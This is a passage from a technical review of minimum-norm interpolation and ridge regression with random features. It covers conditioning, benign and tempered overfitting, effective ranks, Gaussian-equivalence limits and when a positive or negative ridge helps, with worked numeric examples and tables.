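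Their risk theorems also do not cover values of N near m. With 150 samples, δ = 0.01 and C = 4, the overparameterised bound applies only from about 55,700 features, far above the threshold at 150.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) avoids this problem with a two-sided approximation of the test error of random-feature ridge regression, under a concentration assumption on the eigenfunctions of the feature map. With high probability, the test error matches a deterministic formula up to a relative error of order 1/√N + 1/√m, ignoring logarithms. If the formula has a peak much larger than this error, the test error must have one too.

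### What good conditioning does guarantee

When the conditioning theorem applies, every set of labels very probably has an exact fit, and label noise changes the fit's coefficients only slightly if N is much larger than m. These guarantees hold for any target, including those outside the class that the risk theorem covers.

When N is much larger than m, the random draw of the features also has little effect on the test error. Wang and Zhu show that, for nearly perpendicular inputs, the test error of the random-feature fit differs from that of kernel regression with K by at most order √(m/N), up to logarithmic factors. The test error then depends mainly on how well kernel regression with K predicts.

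Liao and colleagues (2025) prove a risk bound for Cauchy weights and fixed inputs. They define ‖f‖_ρ² as the average of |a(ω)|² instead of its maximum, which admits more targets. The theorem keeps the conditions of their conditioning theorem, including a weight scale s of at least (1/Δ) log(m/η) for inputs at least Δ apart, and adds three assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a bounded domain.
- The labels are noiseless.
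- The difference between the fit and a sample-average model like g has slope at most L.

Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest training input. Liao and colleagues summarise their bound on the integrated squared error as a quantity of order

(1/N + h² + h^d) ‖f‖_ρ².

The constant hidden in the h² term includes L². L depends on the fitted function, and the theorem does not bound it. As s grows, the fit becomes steeper near the training inputs, so L can grow too.

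This bound is also larger than the zero predictor's error. That error is the integral of |f|², which is at most (2/s)^d ‖f‖_ρ² by Parseval's theorem. The scale condition makes this at most (2Δ/log(m/η))^d ‖f‖_ρ². On a connected domain h is at least Δ/2, so for m/η ≥ 55 the integral is at most h^d‖f‖_ρ². With the theorem's constants, the bound's h^d term alone is at least four times as large.

The minimum-norm fit can have lower risk than the zero predictor, although the bound on its risk cannot. In one example, 100 inputs are equally spaced on the unit interval, the target is 1 everywhere, and the limiting kernel is exp(−s|x − z|). Between two neighbouring inputs a distance Δ apart, the fit is cosh(su)/cosh(sΔ/2), where u is the distance from their midpoint. For η = 0.45 and the smallest s that the theorem allows, the fit drops from 1 at the training inputs to 0.13 halfway between them. Its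 risk is 0.46, compared with 1 for the zero predictor.

Because the theorem requires s to grow faster than 1/Δ, more data make the fit worse, and the risk rises to 0.79 with a million inputs. With s = 1 and 100 inputs instead, the fit stays within 0.00002 of the target, even though the condition number of K is about 15,000.

Yu and Schaeffer state that similar risk bounds follow for Student's t weights. They say minimum-norm interpolation is sensitive to noise and outliers, and for noisy data they add a penalty on high-frequency coefficients.

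### Leaving out one sample

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, link conditioning to test error in a different way. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means minimising the training error.) They define leave-one-out stability as the average increase in squared error at a training sample when the fit omits that sample. An interpolator has zero error at every sample it fits, so its stability is its average squared error at the omitted sample. This equals the expected test error, on noisy labels, of a fit to m − 1 samples.

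Their proof bounds the change in squared error by a multiple of the distance between the two fitted functions. It then bounds that distance, for minimum-norm fits, by

(√λ_max/λ_min) · κ · ‖y‖,

where λ_max and λ_min are the extreme eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and κ is its condition number. The resulting bound on the expected test error, beyond the lowest error that any function in the class can achieve, is C_1β_1 + C_2β_2. Here β_1 is the average of the expression above, and β_2 is the average of (√λ_max/λ_min) · κ² · ‖y‖². For a kernel with bounded values, C_1 and C_2 do not depend on m.

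A better condition number lowers this bound, but not enough to make it useful with many samples. If every input has similarity 1 with itself, the eigenvalues average 1, so λ_max is at least 1 and λ_min is at most 1. Therefore β_2 is at least the average of ‖y‖², which is m times the mean squared label. Predicting zero for every input gives an error on noisy labels equal to the mean squared label, so the bound exceeds that error once m is greater than 1/C_2, whatever the condition number.

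Rangamani and colleagues also wrongly infer from their upper bound, which the minimum-norm fit minimises, that this fit has the lowest test error of all interpolating fits. The optimal interpolator of Oravkin and Rebeschini is a counterexample. In a supporting simulation with 200 noiseless samples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, test error rose as Rangamani and colleagues added longer null-space vectors to the minimum-norm fit. This matches the average effect that Muscarnera and colleagues calculated for adding random null-space vectors, but it does not rule out other vectors that would lower the error.

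When the kernel matrix is exactly the identity, the fit is the sum of y_j k(x, x_j) over the training samples. Omitting sample i removes one term and changes the prediction at x_i from y_i to 0. The leave-one-out error is therefore the mean squared label, the same as for the zero predictor, even though the condition number is 1.

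## What decides whether a minimum-norm fit predicts well?

A minimum-norm fit predicts well if most of the target lies in a few directions along which the features vary strongly, and if the fit to the noise is spread over a very large number of directions along which they vary weakly. The condition number of A doesn't measure either property.

Treat the N feature values at a random input as a random vector. The feature directions are the N perpendicular eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the features along direction i, with λ_1 the largest. (A plain λ still stands for the ridge penalty.) Suppose the features have mean zero and the target is a linear function of them, with coefficient β_i along direction i. Direction i then contributes λ_iβ_i² to the target's mean square, which is the risk of the zero predictor.

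### One strong direction and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose there are 100 samples and 10,001 independent Gaussian features. One feature has variance 1 and the other 10,000 have variance 0.001. The target equals the variance-1 feature, so the zero predictor has risk 1. The labels contain noise of variance ν².

Let z be the column of A that holds the strong feature's values, and let W hold the other 10,000 columns. Then AA* = zz* + WW*. Each diagonal entry of WW* is a sum of 10,000 squares with mean 0.001, so it is close to 10. The off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.1. If we replace WW* by 10I, the minimum-norm fit gives the strong feature the coefficient

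z*(zz* + 10I)⁻¹y = z*y/(‖z‖² + 10).

Ridge regression on the strong feature alone, with a penalty of 10, would give exactly this. Since ‖z‖² is about 100, the coefficient shrinks from 1 to about 100/110 ≈ 0.91, which adds (10/110)² ≈ 0.008 to the risk.

Noise adds a variance of 100ν²/110² ≈ 0.008ν² to the strong coefficient. The weak features fit nearly all the rest of the noise, which requires coefficients with a squared length of about 10ν². Their 10,000 small contributions add up to this noise at a training input but mostly cancel at a new one. Each weak feature has variance 0.001 at a new input, so together they add only about 0.010ν² to the risk.

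The total risk is therefore about 0.008 + 0.018ν², although the fit reproduces every noisy label. Least squares on the strong feature alone would have a risk of about 0.010ν².

If WW* were exactly 10I, the condition number of AA* would be 110/10 = 11. The eigenvalues of WW* range from about 8.1 to 12.1, which raises the condition number to about 14. The table shows variations of the example, all with 100 samples, 10,001 features and a target of mean square 1.

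| Variance of the strong feature | Variance of the others | Target lies along | Condition number of AA* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Strong feature | 14 | 0.008 + 0.018ν² |
| 1 | 0.001 | One weak feature | 14 | 1.00 + 0.018ν² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | Strong feature | 12 million | 0.020ν² |
| 1 | 1 | Any feature | 1.5 | 0.99 + 0.010ν² |

Isotropic features, which have the same variance in every direction, give the best condition number, but the fit is hardly better than predicting zero. It spreads the noise so thinly that the noise does little harm, but it also spreads the signal too thinly to be useful. When the weak features have variance 10⁻⁹, AA* is close to singular and the coefficients have a squared length of about 10⁷ν². The fit still predicts well because these large coefficients multiply features that are tiny at every new input.

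### The exact size of the built-in ridge

The penalty of 10 came from an approximation. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, derive the exact value for large m and N of the same order. They assume that the features, once rotated and rescaled to variance 1 in every direction, are independent with light tails. The fit then behaves like a ridge fit in a simpler problem, and the penalty per sample τ is the only positive solution of

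Σ λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = m, summed over all N directions.

The fit retains the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + τ) of the coefficient along direction i and loses the fraction s_i = τ/(λ_i + τ). In the example with weak variance 0.001, τ is 0.0999, so mτ is 9.99, very close to the rough calculation's value of 10.

The retained fractions always add up to m, so a larger fraction for one direction leaves less for the others. A direction with a fraction of 1 is learned completely. In the example, the strong direction has a fraction of 0.91, and each weak one has about 0.01.

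The risk depends on how the units are distributed. Let D be the sum of the squared retained fractions, divided by m. Errors along one direction act as noise in the others, so the effective noise variance is ν² plus the risk itself, and a fraction D of it ends up in the predictions:

risk = Σ λ_iβ_i²s_i² + D(ν² + risk).

Solving for the risk gives

risk + ν² = (Σ λ_iβ_i²s_i² + ν²)/(1 − D).

For a given total of m units, D is small when most of the units are divided in tiny amounts among very many directions. In the example, D is 0.018 and the formula gives a risk of 0.0084 + 0.0184ν². For isotropic features, this formula matches the earlier risk formula up to a difference that vanishes as m grows.

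The left-hand side is the expected squared error on fresh noisy labels. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) analyses the ratio of the interpolator's error to that of the best ridge fit. This ratio is at most 1/(1 − D), whatever the target. For the isotropic features in the table, the bound is 1.01, so interpolating raises the error by at most 1% compared with the best ridge penalty. Overfitting therefore does little harm here, but the interpolator still predicts poorly because even the best ridge fit is nearly useless.

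### Effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned the requirement of many weak directions into a theorem for finite m. They use two measures of how many directions remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (Σ λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λ_i)²/(Σ λ_i²), with all sums over i > k.

Both are called effective ranks. Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and are smaller if the variances are unequal. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

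The theorem has these assumptions:

- The features have mean zero, and after rotation and rescaling they are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The labels are a linear function of the features plus noise, which also has light tails.
- The data are in general position, so that an exact fit exists.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bm, where b is a constant. The strong directions are the first k*. If k* is at least a certain fraction of m, the expected risk is at least a constant times ν². Otherwise, the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

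ν²(k*/m + m/R_{k*}).

This is a lower bound on the expected risk. If log(1/δ) is below a constant times m, multiplying this bound by log(1/δ) gives an upper bound on the noise's contribution that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The term k*/m is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from m noisy labels. The other term comes from the weak directions, which together act as a ridge penalty of size S, the sum of their variances. The noise e gives the coefficient in direction i a variance of about λ_i‖e‖²/S², which adds λ_i²‖e‖²/S² to the risk at a new input. Summing over the weak directions, with ‖e‖² about mν², gives ν²m/R_{k*}.

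In the spiked example, r_0 is 11, while r_1 and R_1 are both 10,000, so k* = 1 for any b between 0.11 and 100. The bound is ν²(1/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.020ν², close to the 0.018ν² found above. For isotropic features, k* = 0 and the bound is 0.010ν².

The theorem's bound on the signal error is much looser. It is at least of order ‖β‖²λ_1√(r_0/m), or 0.33 in the example, compared with the true 0.008. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, improved it. For any suitable split into k strong directions and a weak remainder, they bound the signal error by a constant times

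Σ_{i>k} λ_iβ_i² + (S/m)² Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/λ_i.

The model fails to learn any part of the target that lies in the weak directions, and the built-in ridge shrinks the rest. The bound is 0.01 for a target along the strong feature and 1 for a target along a weak one.

Tsigler and Bartlett assume that the features are light-tailed, though not necessarily independent, and that the condition number of WW*, the contribution of the weak directions to AA*, is at most L. Their constants grow as L² for the noise and L⁴ for the signal. In the spiked example, L stays at about 1.5 when the weak variance falls from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹, while the condition number of AA* rises from 14 to 12 million. Good conditioning therefore matters for prediction only in WW*, the part of AA* that absorbs the noise.

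Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, collect from recent papers the conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for the risk to vanish as m and N grow. Translated into the terms used here, all of the following must tend to zero:

- k*/m, the number of strong directions per sample, multiplied by ν²
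- the built-in ridge per sample, S/m, multiplied by the squared length of the target's coefficients in the strong directions
- the mean square of the part of the target in the weak directions
- m/R_{k*}, multiplied by ν²

Statisticians call overfitting benign when the risk vanishes in this way. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) uses the same split into strong and weak directions for binary classification, and its results suggest that benign overfitting requires this split there too.

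### Other norms

With isotropic features, the minimum-Euclidean-norm fit predicts poorly because it spreads the signal over all directions. Minimising other norms can work much better when the target depends on only a few features. Adamczak and colleagues describe an earlier result for m samples, m² isotropic Gaussian features and a target equal to one feature. Among all exact fits, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients has a risk of order ν²/log m. Minimising the sum of |c_k|^q instead, with q slightly above 1, gives a risk close to order ν²/m, up to logarithms. The minimum-Euclidean-norm fit has a risk of about 1 − 1/m even without noise.

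The norm's exponent q controls a tradeoff between preserving the signal and spreading out the noise. A value near 1 favours sparse coefficients, which preserves the signal but concentrates the noise on fewer features. A value near 2 spreads the noise evenly, but it spreads the signal too.

These results relied on Gaussian features, and work in 2026 has relaxed that assumption. Adamczak and colleagues prove upper bounds on the risk for every q above 1, for features with unequal variances and several kinds of non-Gaussian distribution. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* proves sharp bounds for q between roughly 1 and 2 with independent, light-tailed features of equal variance. In a companion paper with the same title, Kur and Pathak use geometric methods to rederive a known risk of about ν²/log(N/m) for sparse targets, with Gaussian features and q = 1. With 100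 samples and 10,000 features this is 0.22ν², though the correction terms are large at that size.

### Exact results for random features

Random features don't satisfy the assumptions of Bartlett and colleagues or of Han and Xu, because all N features are functions of the same d input coordinates and so are not independent even after rotation. Mei and Montanari calculate the risk for random features φ(⟨x, ω⟩), drawing the inputs x and weights ω uniformly from spheres and letting m, N and d grow in fixed proportions. The target is a linear function plus a random nonlinear part with no preferred direction.

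Their general formula is long, but in the ridgeless limit with N above m it simplifies. Let P be the mean square of the target's linear part and Q that of its nonlinear part. Let q now be the squared linear Hermite coefficient of φ divided by the sum of the squared coefficients of higher degree, which is 2.75 for ReLU. The share s of the linear part that the fit loses when N is very large is the solution between 0 and 1 of

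m/d = (1 − s)(s + 1/q)/s.

With D = (d/m)(1 − s)², the risk is

Q + [Ps² + D(Q + ν²)]/(1 − D) + (Ps + Q + ν²) · m/(N − m).

The last term is the extra error from having finitely many features. It diverges at N = m and falls steadily as N grows beyond m. The signal error and the noise error both contain this term, so both peak at the interpolation threshold and fall beyond it.

The table applies the formula to ReLU features with m = 3d, a linear target of mean square 1 and ν² = 0.25. Here s is 0.145 and D is 0.244. The last column repeats the earlier results for 100 samples and isotropic Gaussian features.

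| N/m | Signal error | Noise error | Risk | Risk with isotropic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 2.58 | 4.06 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Each extra isotropic feature adds a new, unrelated direction, and the target spreads over all of them, whereas each extra random feature is another noisy measurement of the same d input coordinates. Apart from a constant, ReLU features have d strong directions, each with a variance of about 0.25N/d, and their remaining directions have a variance of about 0.09. Doubling N doubles both the strong variances and the built-in ridge, so the share of the signal that the fit retains does not fall, while the noise spreads over twice as many weak directions.

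Hastie and colleagues find the same behaviour in a simpler latent-space model, where every feature is a random combination of a few hidden variables plus independent noise. If the target depends on the hidden variables, the risk can keep falling as N grows. If the target's coefficients are spread evenly over all feature directions, the risk behaves much as it does with isotropic features.

Some noise error remains even with many features. It levels off at 0.32ν² with m = 3d, where there is one strong direction for every three samples, and at 0.10ν² with m = 10d.

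The signal error peaks even without label noise, because N random ReLU features cannot exactly represent a linear function when m, N and d are proportional, and the part they miss acts as noise.

In simulations with d = 100 and m = 300, the measured risk agreed closely with the formula. The proof keeps the ridge penalty λ > 0 fixed as the dimensions grow, and only then lets λ go to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but do not prove, that the minimum-norm fit has the same limiting risk.

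### Which degrees the model can learn

In this proportional regime, the model learns only the linear part of the target, however many samples it has per dimension. To learn higher-degree parts, the number of samples m must grow as a higher power of d. Mei and Montanari cite a theorem showing that when m lies between d^k and d^(k+1), with a small margin at both ends, a very wide model can learn only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k or lower. The same limit applies to N when the number of samples is unlimited, so in an overparameterised model the limit comes from m, the smaller of the two.

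Counting directions explains these thresholds. In d dimensions there are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree exactly k, and they share the features' degree-k variance almost equally. If m is much larger than d^k/k!, the degree-k polynomials are strong directions. The polynomials of the next degree outnumber the samples, so each is too weak to learn, and together they form part of the built-in ridge.

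For example, with d = 100 there are 100 linear directions, 5,050 of degree 2 and about 4.4 million of degree 4. Degree 3 is left out because the ReLU's Hermite coefficient of that degree is zero. The table gives the risk of very wide ReLU models for targets of mean square 1. The risks come from the formula for independent features, with the Hermite coefficients as approximate variances.

| Samples | Target of degree 1 | Target of degree 2 | Target of degree 4 | Added by noise |
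|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.27ν² |
| 50,000 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.11ν² |

With 1,000 samples, the model learns linear targets but barely learns quadratic ones. With 50,000, it learns both. On a degree-4 target, its risk is higher than the zero predictor's at both sample sizes, because it fits the target's values at the training inputs as if they were noise.

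### When Gaussian stand-ins fail

The last table treats the features as Gaussian, a substitution that has strong support for squared error. Mei and Montanari show that their risk formula also holds exactly for a Gaussian model in which independent Gaussian noise replaces the nonlinear part of each feature. Wen, Hu and colleagues report in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) that others have since extended this equivalence to ridge regression with m and N growing as powers of d.

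Wen and colleagues find the limits of the Gaussian stand-in by letting m and N grow in proportion to d². Their main example is a target that depends on the input only along a single direction u. With enough samples to learn quadratic functions, the fitted function contains a multiple of ⟨u, x⟩² − 1. This term is a shifted square of one Gaussian variable, so its distribution is skewed, whereas the Gaussian stand-in has a symmetric distribution with the same mean and variance.

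The mean squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the stand-in still predicts it correctly if the model is also trained on squared error. It fails if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. In experiments with 50-dimensional inputs and ReLU features, the stand-in gave wrong test errors for models trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers. It also gave wrong misclassification rates on new inputs for models trained on squared error. For a target made of random polynomials, which has no special direction, its predictions were correct in every case.

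A conditional Gaussian model fixes this by keeping the input's component along u, including its square, unchanged and replacing only the rest of each feature with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues prove that this model gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of losses and targets. Their theorem assumes a positive ridge penalty.

| Source | Features covered | Ridge penalty |
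|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Independent after rotation | None |
| Tsigler and Bartlett | Light-tailed, possibly dependent | None or positive, sometimes negative |
| Han and Xu | Independent after rotation | None or positive |
| Mei and Montanari | Actual random features, N and m proportional to d | Positive, then taken to zero |
| Wen and colleagues | Actual random features, N and m proportional to d² | Positive |

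### Noisy data in low dimension

In a fixed low dimension, collecting more data usually does not make an interpolator's noise error vanish. For example, very wide models with Cauchy-weighted Fourier features on a line have the Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − z|) as their limiting kernel. As the inputs become dense, the minimum-norm fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring data points. At a fraction u of the way between two neighbours with noise e_1 and e_2, the fit's error from noise is (1 − u)e_1 + ue_2. Its variance is ν²((1 − u)² + u²), which averages to 2ν²/3 over the gap. The risk for a smooth target therefore tends to 2ν²/3 rather than zero.

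The formula for independent features shows how this depends on the kernel. For a fixed kernel the signal error vanishes as m grows, provided that the kernel can represent the target, and the noise adds ν²D/(1 − D). Suppose that the variances λ_k fall like k^(−α), with α above 1. Replacing the sums by integrals and using

∫ dx/(1 + x^α)² = (1 − 1/α) ∫ dx/(1 + x^α), from 0 to infinity,

gives D = 1 − 1/α, so the risk tends to (α − 1)ν². Overfitting of this kind, where the noise does limited but permanent damage, is called tempered. It is catastrophic if the risk grows without limit.

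| Decay of λ_k | Example | Noise error for large m | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k log^β k), β > 1 | Extremely rough kernels | Falls like ν²/log m | Benign |
| k^(−α), α > 1 | Laplacian kernel in d dimensions, α = 1 + 1/d | (α − 1)ν² | Tempered |
| exp(−k/a) | Gaussian kernel on a line | About (m/a)ν² | Catastrophic |

For the Laplacian kernel on a line, the formula gives ν² instead of the exact 2ν²/3. The kernel's features are far from Gaussian in one dimension, so the Gaussian approximation gets the type of overfitting right but not its size. In d dimensions the formula gives ν²/d, so the predicted harm from overfitting shrinks as the dimension grows. This fits a remark by Mei and Montanari that it is somewhat unnatural for interpolators to be optimal in low dimension.

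Bartlett and colleagues prove, under their independence assumption, that if the variances λ_k equal k^(−α) log^(−β)(k + 1) and do not change with m, overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. The variances then fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum, and even so the risk falls only logarithmically.

Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the kernel changes with m. Bartlett and colleagues start from variances that decay exponentially and add the same small amount ε to each of N directions. Overfitting is then benign if N grows faster than m and the total added variance Nε is small compared with m, but not exponentially small. The spiked example has this structure, with a total variance of 10 in the weak directions.

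The same idea works in low dimension if we add a narrow spike, such as ρ exp(−|x − z|/h), to a smooth kernel, with h far below the distance between neighbouring inputs. The spike equals ρ between a training input and itself and is nearly zero between different training inputs, so it adds approximately ρI to the kernel matrix. It is also nearly zero between the training inputs and a new input many multiples of h away from them. The minimum-norm fit therefore nearly equals a ridge fit with the smooth kernel, except in narrow spikes that reach the noisy labels. On a line, if h is a thousandth of the spacing between inputs, 1% of new inputs lie within 5h of a training input. A random-feature model obtains such a kernel by adding Fourier features with very high frequencies and small amplitudes.

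Bartlett and colleagues also mention interpolators that avoid the problem without minimising a norm. These predict with weighted averages of the labels, using weights that become infinite at the training inputs, and with a suitable bandwidth they achieve the best possible rates of convergence.

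## When should one add a ridge, and how should a fit be computed and checked?

A ridge helps when the labels are noisy or N is close to m. It can do harm when noise is low and the features already shrink the fit too much.

A ridge λ replaces AA* by AA* + λI, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. The condition number of the matrix to invert falls from s_max²/s_min² to

(s_max² + λ)/(s_min² + λ),

which is never more than 1 + s_max²/λ. In return, the fit misses a fraction λ/(s_i² + λ) of the labels' component along u_i.

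In the earlier example of two neighbouring inputs, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. A ridge of λ = 0.1 reduces the condition number from 199 to 19, and reduces the amount that noise adds to the squared length of the coefficients from 100.5ν² to 1.3ν². However, the fit then misses 5% of the labels' component in the strong direction and 91% in the weak one, so the ridge is a good choice when the weak component is mostly noise rather than signal.

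### Finitely many features enlarge a ridge

*Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (Jacot, Simsek and colleagues, 2020) compares ridge regression on N random features with ridge regression on the limiting kernel K. For fixed data, the average fit over the random features is close to the kernel fit with a larger ridge, λ_eff. The paper adds λ to K_N rather than to AA*, which corresponds to a penalty of Nλ in the scaling used above.

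Their proof assumes Gaussian features, meaning that each feature's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance K. Let d_1, …, d_m be the eigenvalues of K. In the eigenvector basis of K, row i of A is √d_i times a vector of N independent standard Gaussians. On the training inputs, the fit multiplies the labels by K_N(K_N + λI)⁻¹. Separating row i from the others shows that the i-th diagonal entry of this matrix is

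d_i g_i / (1 + d_i g_i),

where the numbers g_i all lie close to a common value g when N is large. With λ_eff = 1/g, the entry becomes d_i/(d_i + λ_eff), which is what kernel ridge regression gives. The diagonal entries also add up to N(1 − λg), so λ_eff solves

d_1/(d_1 + λ_eff) + … + d_m/(d_m + λ_eff) = N(1 − λ/λ_eff).

For 100 samples, K equal to the identity and λ = 0.1, the effective ridge is 0.37 with 100 features, 0.17 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. Imitating a kernel fit with a given ridge therefore requires a smaller ridge on the random features, which the equation gives directly. For λ_eff = 0.1 and 200 features, λ should be 0.055.

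This enlargement disappears for interpolators. When N exceeds m, λ_eff is at most λN/(N − m), so it falls to zero with λ. Jacot and colleagues show that the average of the minimum-norm fits is then exactly the minimum-norm fit with K. Having finitely many features adds only random variation around that fit. Their formula for the distribution of the fit, combined with the known mean of an inverse Gaussian covariance matrix, gives the variance at a new input x for N ≥ m + 2:

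P(x)² · y*K⁻¹y / (N − m − 1),

where P(x) is the power function introduced earlier. The variation is large near the threshold and shrinks as N grows. Li, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features*, state an error bound with the same 1/(N − m) behaviour.

With fewer features than samples, λ_eff stays positive even at λ = 0. For 100 samples, 50 features and K = I, it equals 1. Li and colleagues also describe this built-in ridge, but the equation they print sets the sum on the left to N/m, when it should be N.

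### The case for a positive ridge

The best λ can never do worse than λ = 0, because zero is one of the options. Whether to add a ridge depends on whether that best value is positive, zero or negative.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, review the simplest case, which they credit to Dobriban and Wager. If the target's coefficients have no preferred direction, the best penalty is

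λ = Nν²/‖β‖²,

whatever the covariance of the features. It is positive whenever there is noise. The table applies it to the earlier example with 200 isotropic Gaussian features, ‖β‖² = 1 and ν² = 0.25, where the best penalty is 50 for every sample size.

| Samples | Risk with λ = 0 | Risk with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 190 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The ridge removes the peak. With 190 samples it also reduces the condition number of the matrix to invert from about 6,100 to 17.

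Patil and colleagues prove that the risk of an optimally tuned ridge fit never rises as N/m falls, in the limit where m and N grow in proportion and the signal and noise levels stay fixed. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, obtain a similar result for random features of a fixed kernel. With the best ridge, the risk falls as the number of samples or features grows, so infinitely many features are best. Their derivation treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, an assumption that matched their experiments closely.

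### The case for a zero or negative ridge

The formula A*(AA* + λI)⁻¹y can also be used with negative λ, as long as λ is above −s_min². The fit then overshoots the training labels. This can help if weak features have already shrunk the useful coefficients too much.

In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the weak features act as a ridge of about 10, but the best penalty for the strong feature alone would be only ν². *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* therefore uses λ = ν² − 10. This rule works when the weak features are so numerous that they carry almost no noise to new inputs.

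With 10,000 weak features and small ν², the rule puts λ below the permitted limit of about −8.1. The previous section's formula for independent features gives a better answer, though to allow for a ridge, the retained fractions must add up to m − λ/τ instead of m. For ν² = 0.25, the best λ is then about −2.3, which lowers the risk from 0.0130 to 0.0117. Without noise, λ = −7 cuts the risk much more, from 0.0084 to about 0.0008, but it also raises the condition number of the matrix to invert from 14 to about 90. Once ν² exceeds about 0.7, the best ridge is positive.

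Patil and colleagues give a general condition under which the best ridge is negative when N exceeds m. The condition compares the target's alignment with the high-variance directions to the noise level. In one of their examples, the best ridge is still negative at low noise when the target is an equal mix of the strongest and weakest directions. With fewer features than samples, the best ridge is never negative if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ_2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) had already justified negative ridges in a more restricted setting, and predicted in its conclusion that random features would behave similarly.

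The best ridge can also become negative when the test distribution changes. Patil and colleagues removed some digits from the MNIST test set but left the training set unchanged. The best ridge was 1.03 with all digits, 0 without 3 and 4, and −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4.

Simon and colleagues argue that for many realistic tasks, near-interpolation is not merely harmless but necessary for the lowest test error. They study the power-law case from the previous section, where the variance of the features in direction k falls like k^(−α). Suppose that the target's mean square in that direction falls like k^(−β), with β between 1 and 2α + 1. Let the retained fractions add up to qm, so that q = 1 without a ridge and q < 1 with a positive one. Replacing sums by integrals, as before, makes the unlearned part of the target, B, proportional to q^(1−β), and gives D = (1 − 1/α)q. The squared error on noisy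 labels is

(B + ν²)/(1 − D).

Differentiating with respect to q shows that every positive ridge increases this error if

ν² < B(β − α)/(α − 1),

with B taken at q = 1. Two things must therefore hold. The target must be more concentrated in the strong directions than the features' variance is (β > α), and the noise must be small compared with the part of the target that the fit has not yet learned. B shrinks as data accumulate, so at any fixed noise level a positive ridge eventually becomes best.

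Simon and colleagues found that standard image datasets met their criteria when used with the neural tangent kernels of convolutional networks, and that test error was lowest when training error was almost zero. They considered only λ ≥ 0, but note that when λ = 0 is strictly the best of these values, a negative ridge would generally do better. Their counterexample is a task of pure noise, where any fitting increases test error.

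| Situation | Best ridge |
|---|---|
| Labels are pure noise | Infinite, which gives the zero predictor |
| Target spread evenly over all directions | Nν²/‖β‖² |
| N below m, same test distribution | Zero or positive |
| N above m, target mostly in strong directions, little noise | Often negative |
| Power-law case with ν² below the limit above | Zero, or negative if allowed |

### Experiments with noisy data

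Yu and Schaeffer tested a ridge on random Fourier feature models that predict a differential equation's solution from an input function, such as an initial condition. Each input is a list of the function's values on a grid, and a separate fit predicts the solution at each output grid point. They added 5% noise to the training inputs, training outputs and test inputs, except for the Helmholtz equation, where they used 1%.

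Instead of a plain ridge, they penalised

α Σ ‖ω_k‖^p |c_k|²,

with p equal to 2 or 4, which discourages high frequencies most. This is the same as a plain ridge after dividing feature k by ‖ω_k‖^(p/2). The table shows relative test errors with Gaussian weights, averaged over 20 trials.

| Equation | Training samples | Features | N/m | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
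| Advection, square-wave input | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 8.79% | 4.18% |
| Burgers' | About 1,800 | 10,000 | 5.6 | 7.92% | 5.17% |
| Darcy flow | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 5.76% | 4.30% |
| Helmholtz | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 | 8.13% | 5.01% |
| Structural mechanics | 20,000 | 25,000 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 5.86% |

The penalty lowered the error in every case, with the largest gain at the ratio closest to the interpolation threshold. The ratio doesn't fully explain the size of the gain, though. For Navier–Stokes with Student's t weights (ν = 2), the penalty lowered the error only from 5.68% to 5.64%. The Darcy result shows that adding features does not replace a ridge, since the unpenalised fit reproduces the noise even with 100 features per sample.

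For Burgers' equation and Darcy flow, Yu and Schaeffer chose the α that gave the lowest test error, so the errors for the penalised fits are somewhat optimistic. They also did not compare their penalty with a plain ridge, so the benefit of weighting by frequency remains unclear.

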